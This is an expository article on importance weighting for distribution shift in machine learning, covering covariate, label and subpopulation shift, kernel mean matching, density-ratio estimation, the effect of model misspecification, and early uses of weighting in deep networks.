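# Importance weighting before and after deep learning: why it worked for linear and kernel models and often fails for deep classifiers

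## What is importance weighting, and what is it meant to correct?

Importance weighting is a method for training a model on data that differ from the data it will be used on. It multiplies each training example's loss by a number, called the importance weight, so that kinds of examples that are rarer in the training data than in use count for more and over-represented kinds count for less. The method grew out of importance sampling, which estimates an average over one probability distribution from samples of another. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces its use in training predictive models to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira and lists later applications, including active learning and the correction of wrong labels.

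### Training as minimising an average

In supervised learning, every training example pairs an input $x$ (an email, a photograph) with a label $y$ (spam or not, cat or dog). A model $f$ turns inputs into predictions, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which predictions come out. A loss function $\ell$ scores how bad a prediction is given the true label. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

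$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The goal is a low risk, which is the average loss on future examples. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain how the two averages are related in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*. If the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the future ones, then for any fixed model the training average is an unbiased estimate of the risk, meaning that it may be too high or too low on one sample but is right on average over many samples. Under the same condition, the model that minimises the training average converges to the best model in its family as the training set grows.

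### Three ways the data can shift

Both guarantees fail under distribution shift, when the training distribution $p_{tr}(x,y)$ differs from the test distribution $p_{te}(x,y)$. Without some restriction on how they differ, no method can help. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog" and vice versa, which nobody could detect from the pictures alone. Each correction method therefore assumes that some part of the distribution stays fixed.

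Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the label for a given input stays the same. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter deployed in an email client whose users receive much longer messages, from senders in another time zone, but what makes a message spam has not changed.

Label shift is the reverse case, in which the classes change in frequency but the inputs within each class look the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, of which 0.1% show the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it. The true share is probably above 5%, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare tends to underestimate it in doubtful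 cases. Covariate shift would be the wrong assumption here. If the only input were "has a cough", it would mean that the chance of pneumonia given a cough stays constant, but that chance rises during an epidemic.

Subpopulation shift means that the same groups occur in training and in use, but in different proportions. In the cat-and-dog task of *MetaShift* (2022), most training photos show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, while outdoor cats and indoor dogs make up half of the test photos. A classifier that relies on the background will do well on the training mixture and badly on outdoor cats. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Group sizes can differ greatly. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that in a standard set of celebrity photos for predicting hair colour, non-blond women make up 44% of the data and blond men 1%.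 The three kinds of shift overlap. For example, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that groups can also be defined by label alone, which makes the problem one of class imbalance.

### The weighting identity

The correction itself takes two lines of algebra. Write the test average of the loss as a sum over all possible examples, then multiply and divide each term by its training probability:

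$$\mathbb{E}_{te}[\ell(f(x),y)] = \sum_{x,y} p_{te}(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

$$= \sum_{x,y} p_{tr}(x,y)\,\frac{p_{te}(x,y)}{p_{tr}(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_{tr}[w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)]$$

with $w(x,y) = p_{te}(x,y)/p_{tr}(x,y)$. (For continuous inputs the sums become integrals.) The test average of the loss equals the training average of the loss times the importance weight. This holds for any fixed model and any loss, so the weighted training average

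$$\hat R_w(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

is an unbiased estimate of the risk even though the examples come from the wrong distribution.

The ratio simplifies under each kind of shift because whatever stays fixed cancels. Under covariate shift, the weight is $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$ and depends only on the input. Under label shift, it is $p_{te}(y)/p_{tr}(y)$. If 5% of January's patients really had pneumonia, each August X-ray with pneumonia would get a weight of 50 and every other one about 0.95. Under subpopulation shift, the weight is the group's share of the test data divided by its share of the training data, so a blond man in the hair-colour data would get a weight of about 25 if the four groups counted equally.

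The derivation divides by $p_{tr}$, so it needs a coverage condition: anything that can occur in the test data must have some chance of occurring in the training data. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) work through the possible cases in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. If the training data cover more than the test data, the extra examples get weight zero and do no harm. If the test data contain something that the training data lack, the weighted average leaves out its loss and is below the true risk for every classifier. (Their proof needs a loss that is always above zero, as the usual classification loss is.) This happens, for example, when a classifier is trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. The weight of a cartoon would have to be infinite, and the training set contains no cartoons to weight.

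A weighted classifier can still work well when the training data don't cover the whole test distribution. In one of Fang and colleagues' toy tasks, the training points came from only two squares of a four-square grid, and the weighted classifier still classified points in the other two squares well. In a second task with the same design, it failed completely. The identity can't be used to predict which will happen.

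### A worked example

Suppose a classifier is trained on 100 examples, 90 of class A and 10 of class B, but will be used where the two classes are equally common. Each A example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 and each B example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each class has a total weight of 50.

Compare two classifiers, one that answers "A" every time and one that makes mistakes in both classes:

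| Classifier | Errors among 90 A | Errors among 10 B | Unweighted error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Makes mixed errors | 18 | 1 | 19% | 15% |

The useless classifier has the lower unweighted average error. Its weighted average is 50%, exactly its error rate on a balanced test set, and the second classifier's is far lower. Practitioners often skip the exact ratio and set weights proportional to one over the class frequency, a practice that *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) describes. For a balanced test set, these weights differ from the exact ratio only by a constant factor, which does not change which classifier has the lowest average.

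There is a price. In the weighted average a single mistake on a B example moves the error by 5 percentage points, where in the unweighted average it moved it by one. Half of the estimate rests on ten examples. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, which Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives as follows. If every loss has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. An unweighted average of $n_e$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/n_e$. Setting the two equal gives

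$$n_e = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{90 \times 0.556^2 + 10 \times 5^2} \approx \frac{10{,}000}{278} = 36$$

The 100 weighted examples are worth about 36 examples from a balanced population, or about 4 if the split is 99 to 1. In Owen's example, a simulation of a software project's schedule, a poor choice of sampling distribution gave 10,000 samples an effective size of 4.9, and one sample carried 43% of the total weight.

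The formula is a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that it rests on several rough approximations and ignores which quantity is being averaged, although the same weights can work well for one quantity and very badly for another. It still gives the right idea of why people temper their weights. Shimodaira's remedy was to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which accepts some bias in return for less variance. With a power of one half, the effective sample size in the example rises from 36 to 80, but class B carries only a quarter of the total weight instead of the half it has in the test distribution.

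### Two steps: estimating the weights, then training with them

In the example, we could find the weights by counting because the test proportions were given. Usually, the weights have to be estimated. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the method into weight estimation and weighted classification, which trains the classifier on the weighted loss.

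For covariate shift, one can train a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. Given equal numbers of both, the odds it assigns to "test" for an input estimate that input's weight, and this requires no test labels. For label shift, Lipton and colleagues run an existing classifier on the new, unlabelled data and count how often it predicts each class. They know from labelled data how often it confuses one class with another, so they can solve a system of linear equations for the weights. Two papers from 2026, *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* and *Learning under Target Shift*, still estimate the weights first and then use them in training.

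Errors in estimating the weights carry over into training, as Lu and colleagues note. Fang and colleagues (2023) know of no unbiased estimator of the weights, so the weighted average is no longer exactly unbiased when the weights are estimated, though it can still converge to the right value as the data grow. Separating the two steps helps to diagnose failures. If the weights follow from known class frequencies, as with the 90 and 10, and weighting still does nothing, the fault must lie in the training step.

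### Linear models, kernel models and deep networks

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a parameter, adds the results and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. With two features, the boundary between the classes is a straight line. Such a model has few parameters, and on most real data no straight boundary classifies every example correctly, so the model must make errors somewhere. A model family that cannot express the true relation between inputs and labels is called misspecified.

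A kernel model bases its prediction on how similar a new input is to stored examples, as measured by a function called the kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The model multiplies each similarity by a learned parameter and adds the results to get a score. This is a linear model on a transformed version of the input, so much of linear-model theory carries over, but its boundary can curve in the original space.

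A deep network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. (Papers usually call these parameters "weights", but they are unrelated to importance weights.) The last layer is in effect a linear model on the features that the earlier layers compute, and training sets the parameters of all the layers together. Deep networks are generally overparameterised, and Byrd and Lipton (2019) observe in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that they can fit their training sets to perfect accuracy and that people commonly train them until they do.

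Four terms from the training of such models recur throughout the literature. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so it approaches zero as that probability approaches one, without reaching it. Stochastic gradient descent lowers the average loss by repeatedly taking a small random batch of examples and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on that batch. L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, which keeps them small. Early stopping ends training before the training loss is as low as it can go.

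### The puzzle

If a deep network classifies all 100 examples from the worked example correctly, its weighted error is zero. It would also be zero with weights of 1 and 1, or with the weights swapped so that class A got the 5. Cross-entropy does not reach zero, but a flexible enough network can push it arbitrarily close to zero on every example at once, whatever the weights are. The identity still holds, so for any fixed classifier the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. But this does not imply that minimising the average will lead to a different classifier from the one that unweighted training finds. When a straight line has to misclassify some examples, weights of 0.556 and 5 determine which mistakes add less to the loss. A network that makes no mistakes on the training set faces no such trade-off, yet it may still do badly on new examples of class B.

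Experiments from 2019 onwards found that weighting changes what a deep network learns early in training but not the result of long training, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe the present state of the question in much the same terms. Minimising an objective that is unbiased for the test distribution can still produce the classifier that unweighted training would have given.

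## Why did weighting work for linear and kernel models?

A model too simple for the truth has to make errors somewhere, and the importance weights determine where. Take three training inputs, 0, 1 and 2, whose labels follow $y = x^2$ exactly, and fit the straight line $y = ax$, which has a single parameter. Every such line is right at 0, but none passes through both (1, 1) and (2, 4). The weighted squared error is $w_1(a-1)^2 + w_2(2a-4)^2$, which is lowest at

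$$a = \frac{w_1 + 8w_2}{w_1 + 4w_2}$$

Equal weights give $a = 9/5 = 1.8$, and the line is 0.8 too high at $x=1$ and 0.4 too low at $x=2$. Suppose the model will be used where $x=1$ is nine times as common as $x=2$. Setting $w_1=9$ and $w_2=1$ gives $a = 17/13 \approx 1.31$. The error at $x=1$ shrinks to 0.31 and the error at $x=2$ grows to 1.38. Averaged over $x=1$ and $x=2$, the squared error falls from 0.59 to 0.28 on the new mix but rises from 0.40 to 1.01 on the old, even mix.

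With the same data but the model $y = ax^2$, the weighted error is $w_1(a-1)^2 + w_2(4a-4)^2$, which is zero at $a=1$ for any weights.

### A correct model has nothing to gain

Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, treats the general case for models that assign probabilities to labels. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. When the model family does not contain the true model, unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the family member closest to it over the training inputs. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average gap in log-probability between the true model and the fitted one. Weighting each example's loss by $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$ makes the estimate converge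 to the member closest over the test inputs. The slopes 1.8 and 1.31 are these two limits for squared error.

The same paper contains a warning. If the family does contain the truth, the ordinary unweighted estimate is asymptotically optimal, meaning that no choice of weights beats it once the sample is large. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in the slides of *Lecture 3*. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters. At any single input $x$, the expected loss of other parameters $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by

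$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right) \ge 0$$

The true parameters therefore minimize the expected loss at each input separately, so they also minimize any weighted average of that loss over inputs, regardless of which inputs are common.

Weighting can make the estimate worse when the model is correct. Add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels in the example and fit the correct model $y=ax^2$. The unweighted estimate is $(y_1 + 4y_2)/17$, with variance $0.059\sigma^2$. With weights of 9 and 1, the estimate is $(9y_1+4y_2)/25$, with variance $0.155\sigma^2$. Both are correct on average, but the weighted estimate has 2.6 times the variance. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira finds that the best weights lie between uniform weights and the full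 ratio, and selects them with an information criterion, a formula that estimates the expected test loss from the training data.

Econometricians had already used weighting to test whether a regression model is correct. White showed in 1981 that if the model is correct, the weighted and unweighted estimates converge to the same value whatever the weights. An analyst can therefore make up some weights, fit the model with and without them, and take a large gap between the estimates as a sign that the model is wrong.

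### How wrong does the model have to be?

Weighting often doesn't help, even though Shimodaira's result suggests that it should help nearly everywhere once the sample is large, since almost every model is misspecified on real data. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, explain why by fitting straight lines to three kinds of true function. The first is a steep cubic curve over inputs from −1.5 to 2.5. No line fits all of it, but one fits well between −0.5 and 0.5, so weighting can help a lot if the test inputs all fall in that range. The second is a gentle curve that the best line tracks closely everywhere, which leaves weighting little to improve. The third is a straight line except at one unusual input, such as a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared on its own, and weighting matters there only if the test data are concentrated on that exception.

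Their formal condition for not needing weights is pointwise domination: a single setting of the parameters has the lowest expected loss at every possible input. A correct model always satisfies it. So would a model with zero expected loss everywhere, because the usual losses cannot go lower. Since real data hardly ever meet the condition, Wen and colleagues relax it by imagining a game. A learner picks the parameters, and an adversary then picks the weighting that makes the learner's loss as large as possible:

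$$\min_\theta \max_{w} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Here $\Omega$ is a penalty on large parameters and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The adversary can only use weight functions that average 1 and consist of Gaussian bumps of limited height, which represent the plausible shifts. Wen and colleagues prove under mild conditions that if one parameter setting is best under every weighting available to the adversary, ordinary unweighted training finds such a setting. One can test for this by training one model normally and another against the adversary, then comparing their worst-case losses. A clear gap means that weighting could help under some of the shifts.

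They ran the test on eight standard classification data sets, car fuel-economy data from three cities, and the survival times of 1,523 cancer patients. With linear models, the gap was statistically significant only for the car data and the liver-disorders classification set. With Gaussian-kernel models, it was not significant on any data set. They then created actual shifts and weighted the linear models with several methods. Test loss fell on the car and liver data, but on the other data sets it did not fall significantly and sometimes rose.

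Whether a data set needs weighting depends on the strength of the adversary. Wen and colleagues chose a medium one because no data set needed weighting under a weak adversary and all of them did under a strong one. So the experiments rank data sets by how badly a linear model fits them, and the cutoff for needing weighting depends partly on which shifts one expects.

### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching estimates importance weights for covariate shift directly, instead of estimating the training and test densities separately and taking their ratio. Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006), who proposed it in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, argue that a small error in the estimated training density can produce a very large weight, and that estimating two whole distributions is more work than the task requires.

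The method represents each input $x$ by the function $k(x,\cdot)$, which for a Gaussian kernel is a bump centred on $x$. The average of the test inputs' bumps is a smooth function that summarises where the test data lie. The method weights the training inputs so that the weighted average of their bumps is as close as possible to the test average, which requires no test labels. With a Gaussian kernel, two different distributions never have the same average bump, so given the true distributions instead of samples, the matching weights would be exactly $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$.

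With $n$ training inputs $x_i$ and $m$ test inputs $x'_j$, the matching becomes a quadratic programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably:

$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}w^\top K w - \kappa^\top w \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le w_i \le B,\ \ \Big|\sum_i w_i - n\Big| \le n\epsilon$$

The matrix $K$ has entries $K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)$, the similarities among training inputs. The vector $\kappa$ has entries $\kappa_i = \frac{n}{m}\sum_j k(x_i,x'_j)$, which are large for training inputs with many test inputs nearby. The second term therefore raises the weights of training inputs that resemble the test data. The first term holds down the weights of training inputs that have many other training inputs nearby, since those neighbours already represent the region. The constraints cap each weight at $B$ and keep the average weight near 1.

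Recast as covariate shift, the 90-and-10 example from the previous section has 90 training inputs in one tight cluster and 10 in another far away, so the kernel is about 1 within a cluster and 0 between them. The 100 test inputs are split evenly between the clusters, so every $\kappa_i$ is 50. The programme's optimum gives each cluster a total weight of 50, which is 0.556 for each of the 90 inputs and 5 for each of the 10, the same ratios that counting gave.

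On real samples the match is never exact. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the ideal weights, the distance between the two averages is at most of order $\sqrt{B^2/n + 1/m}$, where $B$ bounds the true ratio. If no input is more than ten times as common in the test distribution as in training, 10,000 training inputs give the same guarantee as 100 would without shift. The bound does not grow with the dimension of the kernel's feature space, but it covers only the averages, so individual weights may still be far from the true ratio.

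### Estimating the ratio directly

A second family of methods models the ratio directly as a flexible function $\hat r(x)$, usually a sum of Gaussian bumps. The Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) fits $\hat r$ so that $\hat r(x)\,p_{tr}(x)$ is as close as possible to $p_{te}(x)$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Only one term of that divergence depends on $\hat r$, so this amounts to maximizing the average of $\log \hat r$ over the test inputs while holding the average of $\hat r$ over the training inputs at 1.

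Least-squares importance fitting, from Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), minimises the squared error between $\hat r$ and the true ratio $r$. This looks impossible, since $r$ is unknown, but $r\,p_{tr} = p_{te}$ and so the unknown part drops out:

$$\int (\hat r - r)^2 p_{tr}\,dx = \int \hat r^2\, p_{tr}\,dx - 2\int \hat r\, p_{te}\,dx + \text{constant}$$

The first integral is an average over training inputs and the second is an average over test inputs, so both can be estimated from samples. The result is quadratic in the coefficients of the bumps, so the unconstrained version, which Kanamori and colleagues released as software, only requires solving a system of linear equations. In the two-cluster example, KLIEP and least squares both return 0.556 and 5 again. They differ in how they behave on noisy samples and how much computation they take.

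### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues first repeated a test from Shimodaira's paper, fitting a straight line to data generated by $y = -x + x^3$ plus noise. The training inputs had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the test inputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The unweighted line predicted the test data very poorly. Over 100 trials, weights from kernel mean matching gave a lower test error than the true density ratio or Shimodaira's information criterion.

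Their main experiments took standard data sets and chose the training examples in a deliberately biased way, so that the true selection probabilities were known. They compared unweighted training, weighting by the true probabilities, and kernel mean matching, which had no access to those probabilities. The learners were kernel ridge regression (squared loss with a penalty on the size of the function) and the support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest possible gap between the classes and pays a price for each example on the wrong side of the gap's edge. Six of the 23 results:

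| Data set | Training examples | Unweighted | True ratio | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing (regression) | 3,470 | 2.29 | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| Computer activity (regression) | 1,462 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Ailerons (regression) | 925 | 1.50 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Handwritten digits, 6 or 8 | 104 | 54% | 50% | 16% |
| Breast cancer | 96 | 5% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| German credit | 214 | 28.3% | 28.2% | 28.0% |

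The classification rows give error rates. The regression rows give the squared error divided by the variance of the labels, so 1 is roughly the score of a model that always predicts the average label. Kernel mean matching was the most accurate method in 13 of the 23 experiments and beat unweighted training in all 23. It helped even when selection depended on the label, which breaks the assumption of covariate shift.

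These results are less impressive than the win count. Some of the unweighted regression models were very poor, and in six of the twelve regression tests the model with kernel mean matching still scored worse than 1. Several other differences are smaller than the spread between trials. Huang and colleagues also mention finding no improvement on smaller data sets, which they attribute to the loss of effective sample size. That finding is odd given the clean sweep in their results.

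Huang and colleagues used one fixed kernel width for both the matching and the learning, and they describe the widths as somewhat large. A wide Gaussian kernel produces smooth functions, and they suggest that this is where their method helps. Gretton, Smola and colleagues likewise concluded in *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* (2009) that the correction gives its largest and most consistent gains when the learned function is simpler than one might expect from the data. For flexible kernel models, the benefit was smaller and less dependable. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern five years later, and weighting was no longer needed once the model was not linear.

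### Why flexible kernel models did not fit everything

A Gaussian kernel with $n$ distinct training inputs can pass through any $n$ labels exactly. In principle, then, kernel models faced the same problem as deep networks. In practice, researchers almost always trained them with a penalty on the size of the function. Weighted kernel ridge regression minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(f(x_i)-y_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$$

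and its solution is $f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$ with

$$\alpha = (K + n\lambda W^{-1})^{-1}y$$

where $W$ is the diagonal matrix of importance weights. The weights appear only in the product with $\lambda$. As Huang and colleagues point out, weighting here amounts to adjusting the penalty for each example separately, with less regularisation where the weight is higher.

If the training inputs are so far apart that $K$ is the identity matrix, the prediction at a training input is $y_i/(1+n\lambda/w_i)$. With $n\lambda = 1$, an example with weight 0.556 gets a prediction of 36% of its label, and an example with weight 5 gets 83%. With $n\lambda = 0.001$, the predictions are 99.8% and 99.98% of the labels. At $\lambda = 0$, the solution is $K^{-1}y$, which does not depend on the weights.

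The support vector machine behaves similarly. Its solution assigns each training example a coefficient that measures how strongly the example influences the boundary. The weights only cap these coefficients, at $w_i C$ for example $i$, where $C$ is the penalty for margin violations. If $C$ is so high that no example reaches its cap, the weights have no effect and the result is the max-margin classifier.

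In one experiment, Huang and colleagues classified tissue samples as tumour or normal from the activity of 12,600 genes. A biased selection from the 102 samples left roughly 42 normal and 8 tumour samples for training. With 12,600 features, even a linear classifier can separate almost any 50 examples perfectly. Kernel mean matching still gave much higher accuracy than unweighted training across 500 repetitions. The weights enter the support vector machine only through the caps, so some caps must have been binding. The weights mattered here even with more parameters than examples, because the classifier's penalty still affected the solution.

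In the kernel era, researchers also used importance weights to choose the penalty, which controls how flexible the model is. Practitioners set the penalty by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. Under covariate shift the held-out examples come from the wrong distribution too, so researchers weighted the validation errors as well. Kimura and Hino go through the proof that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the test error, but they also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which the weighted estimates were consistently too low.

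### When the weights are large

All of this assumes that the weighted average is a usable estimate of the test loss. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives simple cases in which weighting fails, and proves guarantees that depend on the second moment of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_{tr}[w^2]$. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance of one example's weighted loss is at most $\mathbb{E}_{tr}[w^2\ell^2] \le \mathbb{E}_{tr}[w^2]$. For the 90-and-10 classes, the second moment is $0.9 \times 0.556^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2 \approx 2.78$, and dividing 100 examples by 2.78 gives the effective sample size of 36 from the previous section.

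Under continuous distributions the second moment can be infinite even when every individual weight is finite. Let the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the test inputs have the same mean and standard deviation $s$. Working out the integral gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{tr}[w^2] = \int \frac{p_{te}(x)^2}{p_{tr}(x)}\,dx = \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2-s^2}}$$

At $s=1.3$ this is 1.4, at $s=1.4$ it is 3.6, and from $s=\sqrt2\approx 1.41$ onwards it is infinite. The training data formally cover the test data at every $s$. But when the test distribution is only 1.5 times as wide as the training distribution, a few extreme inputs dominate the average, and collecting more data keeps turning up new extremes with even larger weights.

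Cortes and colleagues prove both upper and lower bounds for the easier case, where the weights are bounded. They still obtain guarantees for unbounded weights with a finite second moment, and use the bounds to design an alternative weighting algorithm. Relative weighting, an alternative to Shimodaira's tempered weights, uses the ratio $p_{te}/((1-\lambda)p_{tr}+\lambda p_{te})$, where $\lambda$ is now a mixing proportion, so no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) argue against reweighting because its justification is asymptotic and its estimation errors are large on finite samples with strong selection bias. They propose a classifier designed for the worst case instead.

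### When is weighting needed at all?

Shimodaira's result concerned models with a fixed number of parameters. Kernel models grow with the data, and for them the question stayed open until recently. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) answered it for kernel ridge regression when the true function belongs to the family that the kernel defines. If the density ratio is bounded, the unweighted method with a carefully chosen penalty is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no method, weighted or not, can have a worst-case error that shrinks substantially faster as the data grow. The penalty is essential, because an estimator that only minimises the training error over the function class is strictly worse under covariate shift, though it does fine without a shift. If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite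 second moment, the paper uses weights, truncated so that none becomes too large.

*Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis from squared error to a broad family of losses, including the margin-based losses used in classification. Its results match the known ones for squared error.

In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) then analyzed the misspecified case, where the model family does not contain the true function. They prove that kernel ridge regression converges to the family's best approximation of the true function, measured over the training inputs with uniform weights and over the test inputs with density-ratio weights. If the family contains the true function, the estimator converges to it under any weighting,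 in agreement with Ma and colleagues. The same effect appeared in the earlier linear example, where the slope was 1.8 or 1.31 depending on the weights, but this result holds in a far more general setting.

Their rates are also slower when the weights can be arbitrarily large. For the simplest family, which has finitely many dimensions, and the least smooth target the theorem allows, the error with bounded weights shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times the data. With unbounded weights the guaranteed rate is $n^{-1/4}$, and halving the error takes sixteen times the data. Clipping the weights at a well-chosen threshold can improve the rate. Some of the slowdown would remain under any method, because a severe shift leaves few training examples in the regions that matter.

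The theorem assumes that the family contains a best approximation to the truth, which limits how much it supports weighting for flexible kernels. A Gaussian kernel can approximate any reasonable function arbitrarily closely, so a best approximation exists only if the truth is already in the family, and then weighting isn't needed. The theorem makes weighting necessary only for restricted kernels, namely linear, polynomial and additive kernels, approximations with a fixed number of features, and kernel counterparts of finite-width neural networks. For the Gaussian kernel, which Huang and colleagues used throughout, the theorem gives no reason to weight when the data are unlimited. Their gains from weighting are still compatible with the theorem, because on a few hundred examples a wide kernel and a strong penalty keep the fitted function much simpler than the family would allow.

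These results are all about covariate shift. Under label shift, even a perfect model of the training distribution is wrong for the test distribution, because the probability of a label given the input has changed. Suppose the August pneumonia detector from the previous section correctly gives an X-ray a 10% chance of showing the disease. If the share of patients with the disease then rises from 0.1% to 5%, the right answer for the same X-ray is about 85%. Weighting corrects this error, which remains however flexible the model is. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) proves that, under label shift, weighted kernel ridge regression converges at the same rate as it would without any shift, with only worse constants.

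For covariate shift, *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) agrees with the earlier theory on when weighting is needed. Unweighted regression suffices when the model family contains the true function and the weights are bounded or have a bounded second moment, and weighting is necessary when the family does not contain it. The successes of the 2000s were mostly in or near the second case, because the models were linear or a penalty restricted them to smooth functions. Wen and colleagues reached the first case just by changing the kernel.

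## What happened when deep networks were trained with weights?

Deep networks are even more flexible than the Gaussian-kernel models for which weighting already made little difference. From about 2015, researchers still applied the same weighting method to them, training with stochastic gradient descent. In 2019, Byrd and Lipton wrote that they knew of no earlier study of how the weights affected the decision boundary a modern network learns.

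### Early uses

Label shift was one of the first applications. Lipton and colleagues estimated class weights from a classifier's confusion matrix and used them to train a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They trained it for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). Their safeguards all concerned the weight estimates. They set every weight to 1 if the confusion matrix was close to singular, and they raised negative weights to 0, because a negative weight would train the network to make mistakes.

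*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) improves the estimated weights by shrinking them towards 1. The weights are $1+\lambda\hat\theta$, where $\hat\theta$ is the estimated shift and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust it. In a test on handwritten digits with 1,000 training examples, unweighted training worked best when there were very few unlabelled examples from the test distribution. Partial weights worked best with between 10 and 500 of them, and full weights with more than 1,000. The paper also reports that unweighted training sometimes beat both its own method and the earlier one. Its theory attributes that risk to noisy weights, a problem that more data would fix.

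In causal inference, the groups are people who did and did not receive a treatment. *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016) trains a network with shared early layers and two output branches, one predicting the outcome with treatment and one without. If a share $u$ of the people received the treatment, each of them gets a weight of $1/(2u)$ and everyone else gets $1/(2(1-u))$. In the paper's infant data, 139 infants received specialist home visits and 608 did not, so the weights are about 2.69 and 0.61, and the two groups count equally. Training included a small L2 penalty on the output branches.

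Learning from logged feedback is a less obvious case. A website's log records which advertisement it showed and whether the user clicked, but not what the user would have done with a different advertisement. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, trained image classifiers on data of this kind. For each image $x_i$, an old and rather poor system had guessed a class $y_i$ with a known probability $p_i$, and the log recorded only whether the guess was right ($\delta_i=0$) or wrong ($\delta_i=1$). The network, which assigns probability $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$ to the same guess, minimises

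$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (\delta_i-\lambda)\,\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

The ratio $\pi/p_i$ is the importance weight, and $\lambda$ is a constant chosen from the training data. The old system's error rate was about 49%. The new network's was between 8.2% and 13%, depending on the amount of feedback, and with enough feedback the network matched one trained on the full labels.

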